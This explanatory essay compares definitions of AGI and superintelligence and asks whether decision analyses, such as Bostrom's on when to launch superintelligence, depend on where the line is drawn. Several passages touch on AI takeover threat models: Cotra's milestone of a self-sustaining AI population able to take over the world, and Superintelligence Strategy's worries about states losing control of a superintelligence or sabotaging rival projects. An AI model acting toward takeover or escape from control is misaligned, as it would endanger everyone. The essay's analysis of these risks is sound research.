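# AGI, superintelligence and decision analysis: do the conclusions depend on where the line is drawn?

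## What do AGI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, also hypothetical, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Several large companies aim to build one or both, and a number of writers have asked whether and when anyone should. Some of them use decision analysis, a method for comparing choices whose results are uncertain. The clearest case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom weighs the deaths that a failed launch (the full deployment of the advanced system) might cause against the deaths that continue without a launch. He declines to define either AGI or superintelligence.

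People use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean quite different things. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take the place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, now at the AI company Google DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People have since defined the term in many other ways.

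### Where the main definitions put the line

OpenAI defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Skills that nobody pays for therefore don't count, and a system that needs a person to steer it doesn't qualify, however capable it is. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see two problems with the economic measure. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. And a measure based on realised economic value would miss a system's ability to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to economic value as a goal for research, and argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the concept of AGI does more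 harm than good. OpenAI's new principles place less emphasis on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Morris and colleagues replace the single line with a grid. One axis is generality, and a system is either narrow (built for a set task, like a chess program) or general. The other is performance, which has five levels above "no AI".

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Name for a general system |
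|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 | Better than all humans | Artificial superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. In September 2023, when a few researchers were already calling the chatbots of the day simply AGI, Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions, and they place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. So one person may use "AGI" to mean a system that does most things about as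 well as an ordinary practitioner, while another may mean one that ranks in the top 1% of practitioners.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the best-known definition of the term, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He did not quantify "greatly". Morris and colleagues' level 5 is easier to reach in one respect, because a system qualifies by outperforming every human on a wide range of tasks, however small the margin.

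*Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building either AGI or superintelligence, sets a much higher bar for AGI. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* divides general-purpose AI into tiers. "Human-competitive" systems, such as the chatbots of 2024, perform at the average human level and sometimes above it. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks as well as a human expert, with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts, can learn new skills efficiently, and needs no oversight. The essay notes that no human being has that kind of intelligence, and compares it to the ten most competent people the reader knows of, from chief executives to scientists and writers, combined into one tireless worker. Superintelligence, the next tier, outperforms what all human experts can do together.

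Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, put AGI far lower and superintelligence at least as high. *From AGI to ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is about how AI might develop after it reaches the human level, so the two terms need to be well apart, but exactly where each begins matters little. They use AGI to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the same as Competent AGI. They use ASI to mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They describe both usages as informal.

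Genewein and colleagues leave the terms loose for a mathematical reason. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate this score in practice. But if intelligence is something like this quantity, it runs along a continuum with no natural break, and Genewein and colleagues need only a large gap in score between an AGI and an ASI. They illustrate the gap with a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and that finishes in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have the technology of 2010. This limit addresses a problem with any definition relative to humans: people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited tools could match a superintelligence on any task by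 first building one.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a system works without supervision and matches, but does not surpass, the best living specialist in every field. It easily meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues would have to put it at level 4, since it equals the best humans but does not outperform them. Keep the Future Human would classify it as full AGI. Genewein and colleagues discuss almost this case and think such a system would arguably count as a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Under Bostrom's 2014 wording, whether it is superintelligent depends on which humans he means, because it greatly exceeds ordinary people in each field but does not exceed the top specialists at all.

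### Why uneven abilities make a line hard to draw

All the definitions so far use some version of "human level". Keep the Future Human mentions two difficulties with this. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, so there is no single level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions that need not rise together in a machine, so an AI can be far above people in some respects and well below them in others. Researchers call such a profile "jagged".

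Current systems fit the description. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) lists what was still difficult for models at the time: applying common sense, updating their knowledge, understanding other people's minds and feelings, and metacognition (monitoring one's own performance and correcting course). Parts of that list may already be out of date. Earlier systems were uneven too, and the unevenness is hard to see from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

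Burnell and colleagues propose measuring general ability with a profile of ten cognitive faculties instead of a single score. The eight basic faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. Testers would give the AI and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then work out what percentage of the people the AI outperforms on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in the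 sample. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

Turning the profile back into a yes or no requires a rule for combining the faculties, and the answer can depend on the rule. Take an invented system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and at the 30th on social cognition. Its average is about the 92nd percentile, which looks like expert level. It passes at the 99th percentile if the rule is "most faculties" but falls below the median if the rule is "all faculties". These three defensible rules put the same machine on both sides of nearly every line in the table above. Morris and colleagues leave this open for their own levels. They do not settle which tasks make a system general, and they hesitate to name the share it must pass, though they guess it will be very high and probably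 below 100%.

The choice of people matters too. Burnell and colleagues want to compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who have the particular skill. In writing computer code, for example, the median of a representative sample is far below the median of programmers. "Median human level" therefore refers to at least two different standards, even in two papers from the same company with several authors in common.

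Better tests would remove some of the uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing ones, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also warn that an AI's score depends on the software and tools around the model, much as a person's arithmetic depends on whether they have a calculator. But better tests would not show how much a weakness in social understanding should count against a strength in mathematics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that disputes about AGI are largely about which abilities are worth having, and that using the same word creates an "illusion of consensus" that hides these disagreements.

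*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI has no clear finish line because AI's jagged abilities will not all arrive together. It recommends that policy instead track three dangerous abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI might threaten national security and still not count as an "AGI" because it cannot fold clothes. The paper still uses the word "superintelligence", which it defines as systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. That term is easier to apply because a system so far ahead of people would have few weak spots to argue over, unlike the systems that come before it.

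### What a decision analysis consists of

A decision analysis begins with a choice that somebody faces, and it may not depend on the terms used to describe that choice. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He contrasts this with Russian roulette, because a person can safely refuse to play, while a patient who refuses the surgery still has the disease.

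Suppose that a patient has a heart condition and can expect to live two more years with it. An operation would cure her. One patient in ten dies during the operation, and those who survive can expect another 20 years. (The figures are invented.) She has two *options*, to have the operation or to decline it. Each option leads to one or more *outcomes*: death on the table, a cure, or a short life with the disease. Each outcome has a *probability*, here 10% for death and 90% for a cure if she goes ahead. And each has a *value*, for which the simplest measure is years of life. The *expected value* of an option is the average of the values of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

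$$EV(\text{option}) = \sum_i p_i \, v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ under that option and $v_i$ is its value. For the operation this comes to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years, and for declining it to 2 years. No patient actually lives 18 years on these assumptions (she gets 20 or none). The figure is what a large number of such patients would get on average, and the usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value.

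The same calculation gives the risk at which she should change her mind. If $p$ is the chance of dying in the operation, the two options tie when 20 × (1 − $p$) = 2, which makes $p$ 90%. The threshold is this high because 20 years is so much longer than 2. If survivors of the operation could expect only 4 years instead of 20, the options would tie at a risk of 50%.

She may also be able to wait. Suppose surgeons will have halved the risk to 5% in a year, and she has a 60% chance of living that long. If she survives, she will have lived that year and can expect 0.95 × 20 = 19 more. If she doesn't, she gets about half a year. Waiting therefore gives her an expected 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 12.2 years, which is more than if she refuses the operation but less than if she has it now. With a milder disease or faster progress in surgery, waiting would be the best option.

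An analyst has to assign values to the outcomes, and counting years of life is only one way to do it. The patient might care more about healthy years than sick ones, or want above all to be alive for a wedding in the spring. Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow for differences in quality of life and use a "person-affecting" view, by which he means counting what happens to people who already exist. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

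These calculations don't use the name of the operation. If the hospital reclassifies the procedure from major to minor surgery, the patient's figure of 18 years stays the same. But if "minor surgery" turns out to mean a different procedure, with a lower risk and fewer years to gain, she has to calculate again. Moving the line between "AGI" and "superintelligence" could likewise change only the label, or it could change which machine is being considered. A machine at the level of the median adult and one that outperforms ten thousand coordinated experts might differ in how likely they are to kill everyone (Morris and colleagues expect most concerns about existential risk to emerge at their two highest levels). They might also differ in how many years of life they could add, or in how long people would have to wait for them. It might also be possible to build the lesser machine and stop there.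 The question is which of these inputs change when the line moves.

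## Why do some analysts decline to define them?

Bostrom does not define AGI or superintelligence, explaining in a parenthesis near the start of his paper that "the considerations in this paper don't depend on exactly how the distinction is drawn". Other writers who avoid defining AGI have different reasons. They may think that the term is useless for policy because AI's abilities are so uneven, that no level of ability matters much in itself, or that AI's effects matter more than its abilities. These reasons support different courses of action, and most of them are inconsistent with leaving both terms undefined and still recommending when to launch, as Bostrom does.

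### What Bostrom's claim covers

He means the distinction between AGI and superintelligence, which his models ignore. The simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, while the general version of the same formula uses death rates before and after "AGI". He does need a line between these systems and weaker AI later in the paper, when he asks how "near-AGI" systems might raise or lower death rates before a launch.

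Bostrom also writes of "considerations", which can stay the same while their weights change. People die while they wait for a launch, the launch might kill everyone, and safety work may make that less likely. These considerations apply to any machine that could greatly extend lives and could also end them. But the heart patient in the earlier example faced the same considerations however many years the operation promised her, and the highest risk worth taking still fell when it promised fewer. Leaving the terms undefined is justified only if Bostrom's advice also stays the same under each of their usual meanings. An analyst can check this by putting the different meanings into the model.

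Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no specific moment when anyone launches superintelligence, because the technology could improve, spread and enter the economy gradually. He models a single launch anyway because it makes the structure of the problem clearer, and he thinks the same considerations should apply to more complicated cases.

This is a common defence of a simplified model, and the footnote contains no further argument for it. In the model, all the danger and all the benefit of a launch arrive together. If deployment is gradual, people might get some of the benefits from early systems, see how those systems behave, and stop if they look dangerous. Bostrom allows for learning in one of his later models, where developers run safety tests and decide whether to keep working, but that learning ends at launch. Gradual deployment could also be worse than the model implies,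 because it might happen without anyone ever deciding to go ahead.

### Naming the dangerous abilities

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drop the term "AGI" in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they need something governments can act on. They would track three abilities (cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research) and attach a policy to each. If a model has expert-level virology skills, its developer should not publish its weights (the numbers that determine what the model can do), because nobody can take them back. The developer should keep the model behind a controlled interface and verify users' identities, so that vetted biologists can use the riskier functions but anonymous customers can't. Advanced hacking ability is also a reason to withhold the weights.

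Autonomous AI research calls for a different response. The three expect that AI systems that design better AI systems could improve very fast and would be the likely route to superintelligence. A state that built superintelligence alone might dominate all the others, or lose control of it. So the three expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build it.

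This approach takes more work to define than "AGI" did, because somebody has to say what counts as expert-level virology or fully autonomous research. *Superintelligence Strategy* keeps the word "superintelligence" for what states are trying to stop one another from monopolising. A loose definition is good enough for that, but a government can't use it to decide when to act, because sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, while AI is still strong in some areas and weak in others. The paper lists setting escalation thresholds, the points at which a state would respond, among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

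The three abilities are all dangers, so they would help an analyst estimate the chance of catastrophe. But a decision analysis like Bostrom's also requires an estimate of how many years of life a successful launch would add. For that, the analyst needs to know what the system can do for medicine, which the three abilities don't cover.

### Whether anything happens at the line

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of ability has special significance, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give no one a reason to act. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project scientists could not have doubted that their bomb worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither as easy to recognize nor as immediate in its effects.

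Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to the release of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use software tools while it reasoned, and that some commentators called AGI. They imagine a much better system of the same design. If asked to play chess, it downloads a chess program and wins. It would outperform people at so many tasks that it would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn a new skill from experience until its developer retrained it, and they think it would probably fail badly at many real-world jobs. AI has advanced since o3, but their main argument is about what happens after a system is built.

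These analysts argue that an invention affects the economy only as people adopt it, and that adoption is slow. Companies have to turn the invention into products, train staff and reorganise work, and legislators have to adapt the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, but it lasted remarkably long.

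Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, meaning how much it can change in the world. People decide how much power to give it. An AI might know enough to do a medical researcher's job, but it can't do that job unless society lets it run experiments on patients. They therefore reject the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which humans could not stay in control.

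If they are right, defining AGI more carefully would waste effort, but Bostrom's model would also be a poor guide. Bostrom agrees with them that there may be no single moment of launch, but they disagree about whether a model that assumes one is still useful. Suppose that a superintelligence worked out how to stop ageing, but the treatment took 30 years to reach most people. Many of those alive at the launch would die before the treatment reached them, so the launch would be worth less to them than the model implies.

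Bostrom makes much the same point about weaker systems. He writes that near-AGI is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. But in his main models, the death rate falls to a very low level as soon as a fully capable system is successfully launched. This requires the fully capable system to get past delays that would hold up a slightly weaker one, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that kind of break.

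They allow one exception, conceding that AI might learn to improve itself without limit. This could enormously speed up progress in AI methods and cause some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, so a system could count as AGI and be nowhere near having it, or the reverse. Their concern is close to the worry about autonomous AI research in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

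Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes two uses of "AGI" (Toner, 2026). Some people use it only to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for them a vague word does no harm. Others use it to predict a phase change, after which things will be very different. Toner advises this second group to name the exact milestone they expect to cause the change and to explain why. Bostrom belongs to the second group. He is specific about what would change (death rates, the quality of life and the risk that everyone dies) but leaves open how capable the system must be to change them.

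### Defining AI by its effects

Another option is to define AI by the change it causes. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know how many people a technology would affect and how deeply. Questions such as whether a machine could be conscious were irrelevant to that purpose.

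Karnofsky admitted that this left a lot to judgement, and added a more detailed version. AI would count as transformative if it met any one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
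- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

A system can therefore be transformative and still lack many human abilities. One that could only analyse scientific papers and design experiments might qualify, though few people would call it a superintelligence.

Karnofsky called even the detailed version "far from precise". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect something much smaller. In a forecasting report, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative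 AI more exactly, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

A number like that makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the transition has happened, but it does not help anyone recognise the system beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor object to definitions based on impact for this reason. Whether AI outperforms people at most paid work depends at least as much on what employers and governments do with it as on the AI, so no laboratory test could settle the question. Karnofsky himself returned to abilities when he discussed forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, focuses on PASTA, his term for AI that can essentially automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

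Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, combines the two approaches. She tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down", and argues that different purposes need different milestones. Her own concern is whether AI could take over the world, so she proposes watching for a population of AI systems that, together with the robots, factories and power stations supporting it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself. Cotra regards it as an advantage that this milestone depends on what people build as well as on what the software can do. She thinks it more likely than not that such a population will exist within ten years.

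Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also given up the term "AGI". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he prefers "powerful AI" because he wants to make his predictions more precise. His description includes abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and actions in the world, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise him for mixing capability with power.

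Bostrom's model is closer to Karnofsky's approach than his talk of AGI suggests. Its inputs are effects: how likely people are to die each year before and after the launch, how good their lives are, and how likely the launch is to kill them all. In the model, "superintelligence" in practice means whatever has those effects. The calculation can therefore run without a definition, but somebody still has to decide which real machines the figures describe.

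### Does the vagueness serve anyone's interests?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't define AGI because they are studying the dispute over what the term should mean and don't want to take a side. They print a table of other people's definitions instead. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender argue that the term is vague because vagueness is useful. In their view, its many definitions mainly serve the financial interests of the people and companies trying to build it, or the mystique of a few fringe ideologies. They argue that promising a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance attracts investment and public money and gives its promoters a way to avoid accountability.

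As evidence that the idea influences policy, they cite Stargate, the AI infrastructure investment presented at the White House in January 2025, and the US House vote for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute agrees that the promise of imminent AGI is distorting many debates about AI's effects on society.

However, the term was vague before there was money in it. According to jasmi.news' *AGI (disambiguation)*, Goertzel wanted a name to set a small research community apart from work on narrow AI, and he offered his own definition only "loosely speaking". This doesn't refute Hanna and Bender, since companies can use an ambiguity they didn't create.

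In March 2024, for example, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that within five years AI would do well on every test people could put to it (Screenvoice, *General AI will be here in five years, believes Nvidia boss*, 2024). In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fridman had asked about an unusual kind of AGI, an AI that could start a technology business and build it up until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026), so Huang's answer doesn't show that his forecast came true three years early. Fridman chose that test, but the headlines were about AGI, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies buy.

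Hanna and Bender's charge would count against Bostrom's advice if the advice depended on the ambiguity. For example, a careless writer could promise cures that only a superintelligence could find, then quote the risks or arrival date of a much less capable AGI. The vagueness can't bias Bostrom's advice if the advice is the same on every reasonable meaning of the terms, no matter who likes the result. Otherwise, leaving the terms undefined keeps readers from seeing that the advice depends on which meaning is chosen.

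Hanna and Bender also mock people who expect AI to bring either limitless abundance or human extinction. Bostrom's simplest model has little more than those two outcomes. Their objection here is a different one, because a precise definition of superintelligence wouldn't answer it. Bostrom would have to add an outcome in which, say, AI makes a few companies rich and people go on dying at the same rate as before.

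The charge is weaker against *Superintelligence Strategy* because a promoter has less room to stretch "expert-level virology" than "AGI". Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is an awkward figure for both sides. Hanna and Bender cite him for the claim that AGI will solve climate change, but he also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which finds the term not very useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of the suspicion. They say AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some system to be AGI, since part of their market value may rest on the promise of it. But they conclude that such a declaration has no implications for policy, whereas Hanna and Bender think the mere promise of AGI is already shaping policy. Both can be right, because people may act on a declaration even if it is a bad reason to act. According to natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, a declaration even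 had legal force under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring AGI.

A company cannot make its AI transformative by announcing that it is, because the term requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But a broad definition makes a forecast easier to satisfy, and that had some bearing on Open Philanthropy's plans. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He said that this estimate depended partly on there being many ways to qualify, and that it was important to the high priority he gave to AI risk. Because he defined the term clearly, readers who would count fewer things as transformative can lower the figure for themselves.

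### Bostrom's earlier remark about definitions

Bostrom said in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* that the differences between the definitions mattered little while AGI was far away and matter more as it gets closer. The article has no date, but it places Huang's five-year forecast in March of the same year, so it must be from 2024. By that reasoning, the definitions should have mattered more in 2026, when Bostrom set them aside, than in 2024.

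The two statements can be partly reconciled. Predicting when AGI will arrive requires a definition, and judging whether existing machines already qualify requires a more precise one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes the date as given rather than trying to answer either question, and asks what would be best if AGI became available in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years.

His advice is harder to reconcile with the earlier remark. In many cases he recommends moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He thinks the most productive period might last only weeks or months. A developer following this advice would have to know when to start the pause. If a system were brilliant at nine kinds of mental work and poor at a tenth, two competent teams could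 disagree about whether it was AGI for longer than the pause is supposed to last.

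## What would make a conclusion independent of the definitions?

A conclusion is definition-independent if it holds under every admissible definition of its terms and the argument for it uses the same definition throughout. A definition is admissible if it is precise and a competent user of the vague word could accept it. "AGI" could reasonably mean a machine at the level of the median adult, or one that ranks with the top 1% of practitioners, but not a pocket calculator. To show that a recommendation doesn't depend on what "AGI" means, an analyst has to check it against each admissible meaning or find a reason why it must hold for all of them.

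Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vagueness, has the same structure. Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many candidate meanings and that no fact singles out one of them as correct. J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, calls these candidates "sharpenings". A colour patch between red and orange counts as red on some sharpenings of "red" and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether the patch is red. But "the patch is either red or not red" is true on every sharpening, so it is determinately true. A conclusion about AGI is independent of the definitions if it is determinately true in this sense.

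Williams rejects any sharpening that counts one patch as red but not a redder one. By the same reasoning, no admissible definition can count one machine as AGI but exclude another that is better at everything. That still leaves many definitions, some of them inconvenient. If Morris and colleagues' lowest level, Emerging AGI, is an admissible meaning of "AGI", hardly any advice about risking everyone's life for a cure for ageing will pass the test, because the chatbots of 2023 reached that level and offered no such cure. An analyst could make almost any conclusion pass by discarding the inconvenient definitions, so readers need to know which definitions the analyst tried.

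### An example with two definitions

Suppose people would live another 30 years on average if nobody ever launched AGI. Some experts use "AGI" for a machine at the level of the median adult (the "weaker machine" below), and others for a machine that outperforms every specialist (the "stronger machine"). The options are to launch or not to launch. All the figures are invented.

| Machine | Chance that it kills everyone | Years of life if it doesn't | Expected years if launched | Break-even risk | Better option |
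|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, with good medical uses | 10% | 50 | 45 | 40% | Launch |
| Weaker, with few medical uses | 10% | 32 | 28.8 | 6% | Don't launch |
| Stronger | 50% | 200 | 100 | 85% | Launch |

If the weaker machine has good medical uses, launching is better under both definitions, so nobody has to settle what "AGI" means before recommending a launch. If it has few medical uses, launching AGI is a slight mistake under the weaker definition and a very good idea under the stronger one. In that case, we can't judge the claim "we should launch AGI" without knowing which machine it refers to.

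The analyst can also calculate the point at which the recommendation changes. At a 10% risk, launching the weaker machine is worthwhile if survivors can expect more than about 33 years of life. So even when the recommendation depends on the definition, the analyst can state exactly which machines it covers.

### Four kinds of conclusion

Conclusions about the form of a trade-off depend least on the definitions. For example, waiting leads to more deaths but may make a launch safer, whatever the exact numbers are.

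The *ranking of options* is less robust. It depends on the numbers but changes only when they cross a threshold. In the example, the stronger machine is five times as dangerous as the weaker one with good medical uses, yet launching ranks first in both cases.

The size of an acceptable risk depends more on the definition, because it changes whenever the benefit does. Under the same two definitions, the break-even risk is 40% for the weaker machine and 85% for the stronger one. An analyst who said "AGI is worth a risk of up to 85%" would be badly wrong about the weaker machine, although the advice to launch it would be right. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the acceptable risk is about 97% if a successful launch gives people 1,400 years instead of 40, and 33% if it gives them 60.

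A *date* is usually the conclusion least robust to a change of definition. To recommend one, an analyst needs to know the benefits, the risks, how fast safety work is reducing the danger, and when the machine could be ready. If engineers could build the weaker machine in three years and the stronger one in fifteen, the advice to "launch AGI in five years" could be followed only if "AGI" meant the weaker machine.

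This order usually holds, but not always. If two machines offered the same benefits but one was far more dangerous, the acceptable risk would be the same for both, but the ranking would reverse. Still, there is a general reason to expect the order. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) cite a "law of decreasing credibility", which Manski proposed for statistical research. Under this law, stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. A date is a strong conclusion that needs many assumptions about the machine, whereas an analyst can describe a trade-off while assuming very little about it.

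### The clarity test

Decision analysts traditionally want clear terms from the start. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found the field, proposed a "clarity test" for every event and quantity in a model. A quantity passes if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, but has no judgement, could state its value without asking what the analyst meant. Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". In *Speaking of Decisions* (2004), he went further and wanted to restrict the field's whole vocabulary to terms that are accurate, familiar and fundamental.

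"The number of people who die in 2040" passes the clarity test, but "AGI arrives before 2040" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how good the machine must be, at which tasks, and compared with whom. Bostrom's death rates before and after AGI pass only in part, because the clairvoyant could give the death rate for any year but couldn't tell which years come before AGI.

A model can fail this test and do no harm. If the clairvoyant asks which machine the decision maker has in mind, and the decision maker would launch either, the missing definition doesn't affect her choice. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* similarly recommends a model that is "good enough to enable agreement about what to do next". The failure is also harmless if the unclear quantity has about the same value under every interpretation. For example, if death rates barely change during the years when experts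 are arguing about whether AGI has arrived, it hardly matters when the period "before AGI" ends.

The failure does matter if somebody has to act when the unclear event happens, for example by starting a pause when AGI arrives. That is true even if pausing then would be the right policy under every definition.

Defining AGI precisely doesn't make a conclusion independent of the definition. An analyst could define AGI by a list of 500 exams with a pass mark for each, and a clairvoyant could then say whether any given machine qualified. But the advice might still be wrong for a machine that narrowly failed the exams, even though some competent users of the word would call that machine AGI.

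### When the definitions favour different choices

When no option is best under every definition, a decision maker may still be able to rule some out. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, as Dominitz and Manski describe it, someone who doesn't know which of several possible states of the world is the real one should first discard any option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Nearly all researchers accept this step, but there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. The same step can be applied to definitions instead of states. If waiting ten years is worse than waiting one year under every admissible definition of AGI, the decision maker can reject the ten-year wait without settling what AGI is.

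The parallel between definitions and states of the world is weaker when it comes to probabilities. Only one state of the world is real, so it makes sense to give each state a probability. But if supervaluationists are right, several definitions are equally good and there is no hidden fact about which is correct, so it is hard to see what it would mean to give a 60% probability to "AGI" meaning the stronger machine.

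Williams studies this problem with a story about a man called Alpha, who is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Somebody called Omega will come out, but the Cabinet changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha or a new person. Alpha, who cares only about himself, can pay a broker $100 now so that Omega will receive thousands. This is a bargain if he is Omega, but otherwise he would do better to spend the money on a last party.

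If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, he could calculate expected values. With the values Williams assigns to the outcomes, investing has an expected value of 0 and refusing has an expected value of −40, so Alpha should invest. But Alpha already knows everything the real Cabinet will do, so he has no probabilities to put into the calculation.

Williams develops a theory on which Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening. He should pick between these acts at random, and the more sharpenings favour an act, the more likely he should be to pick it. He may not compromise by choosing an act that is best on no sharpening. Williams gives the example of a patient on the borderline between life and death, for whom doctors can choose an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If the doctors didn't know whether the patient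 was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams rules out the cheap treatment, because a living patient should get the excellent treatment and a dead one should get none.

Suppose that launching AGI immediately is best on one definition and waiting four years is best on another. On Williams's theory, a government may do either, but it can't justify waiting two years merely because that is the midpoint. It would need an admissible definition on which waiting two years is best. There may well be one, since "AGI" has many intermediate meanings, so the ban on compromise matters less here than in the hospital example.

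The theory also requires choices to be consistent over time. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. If Alpha isn't Omega, he gains by accepting. But if he invests because that is best on one sharpening, then cancels because that is best on the other, he has lost $50 and Omega gets nothing, which is a loss on every sharpening. After each choice, Williams therefore rules out the sharpenings on which it wasn't best, and Alpha must use only the remaining ones for later choices. A government could make the same mistake by spending heavily on AGI because the stronger machine would be worth launching, then cancelling the project because the weaker one wouldn't be.

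Philosophers dispute this theory. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss denies that rationality makes any fundamental demands across time and proposes alternatives to Williams's account. Williams surveys rival approaches in *Indeterminate Oughts* and thinks it is too early to tell which will prove right.

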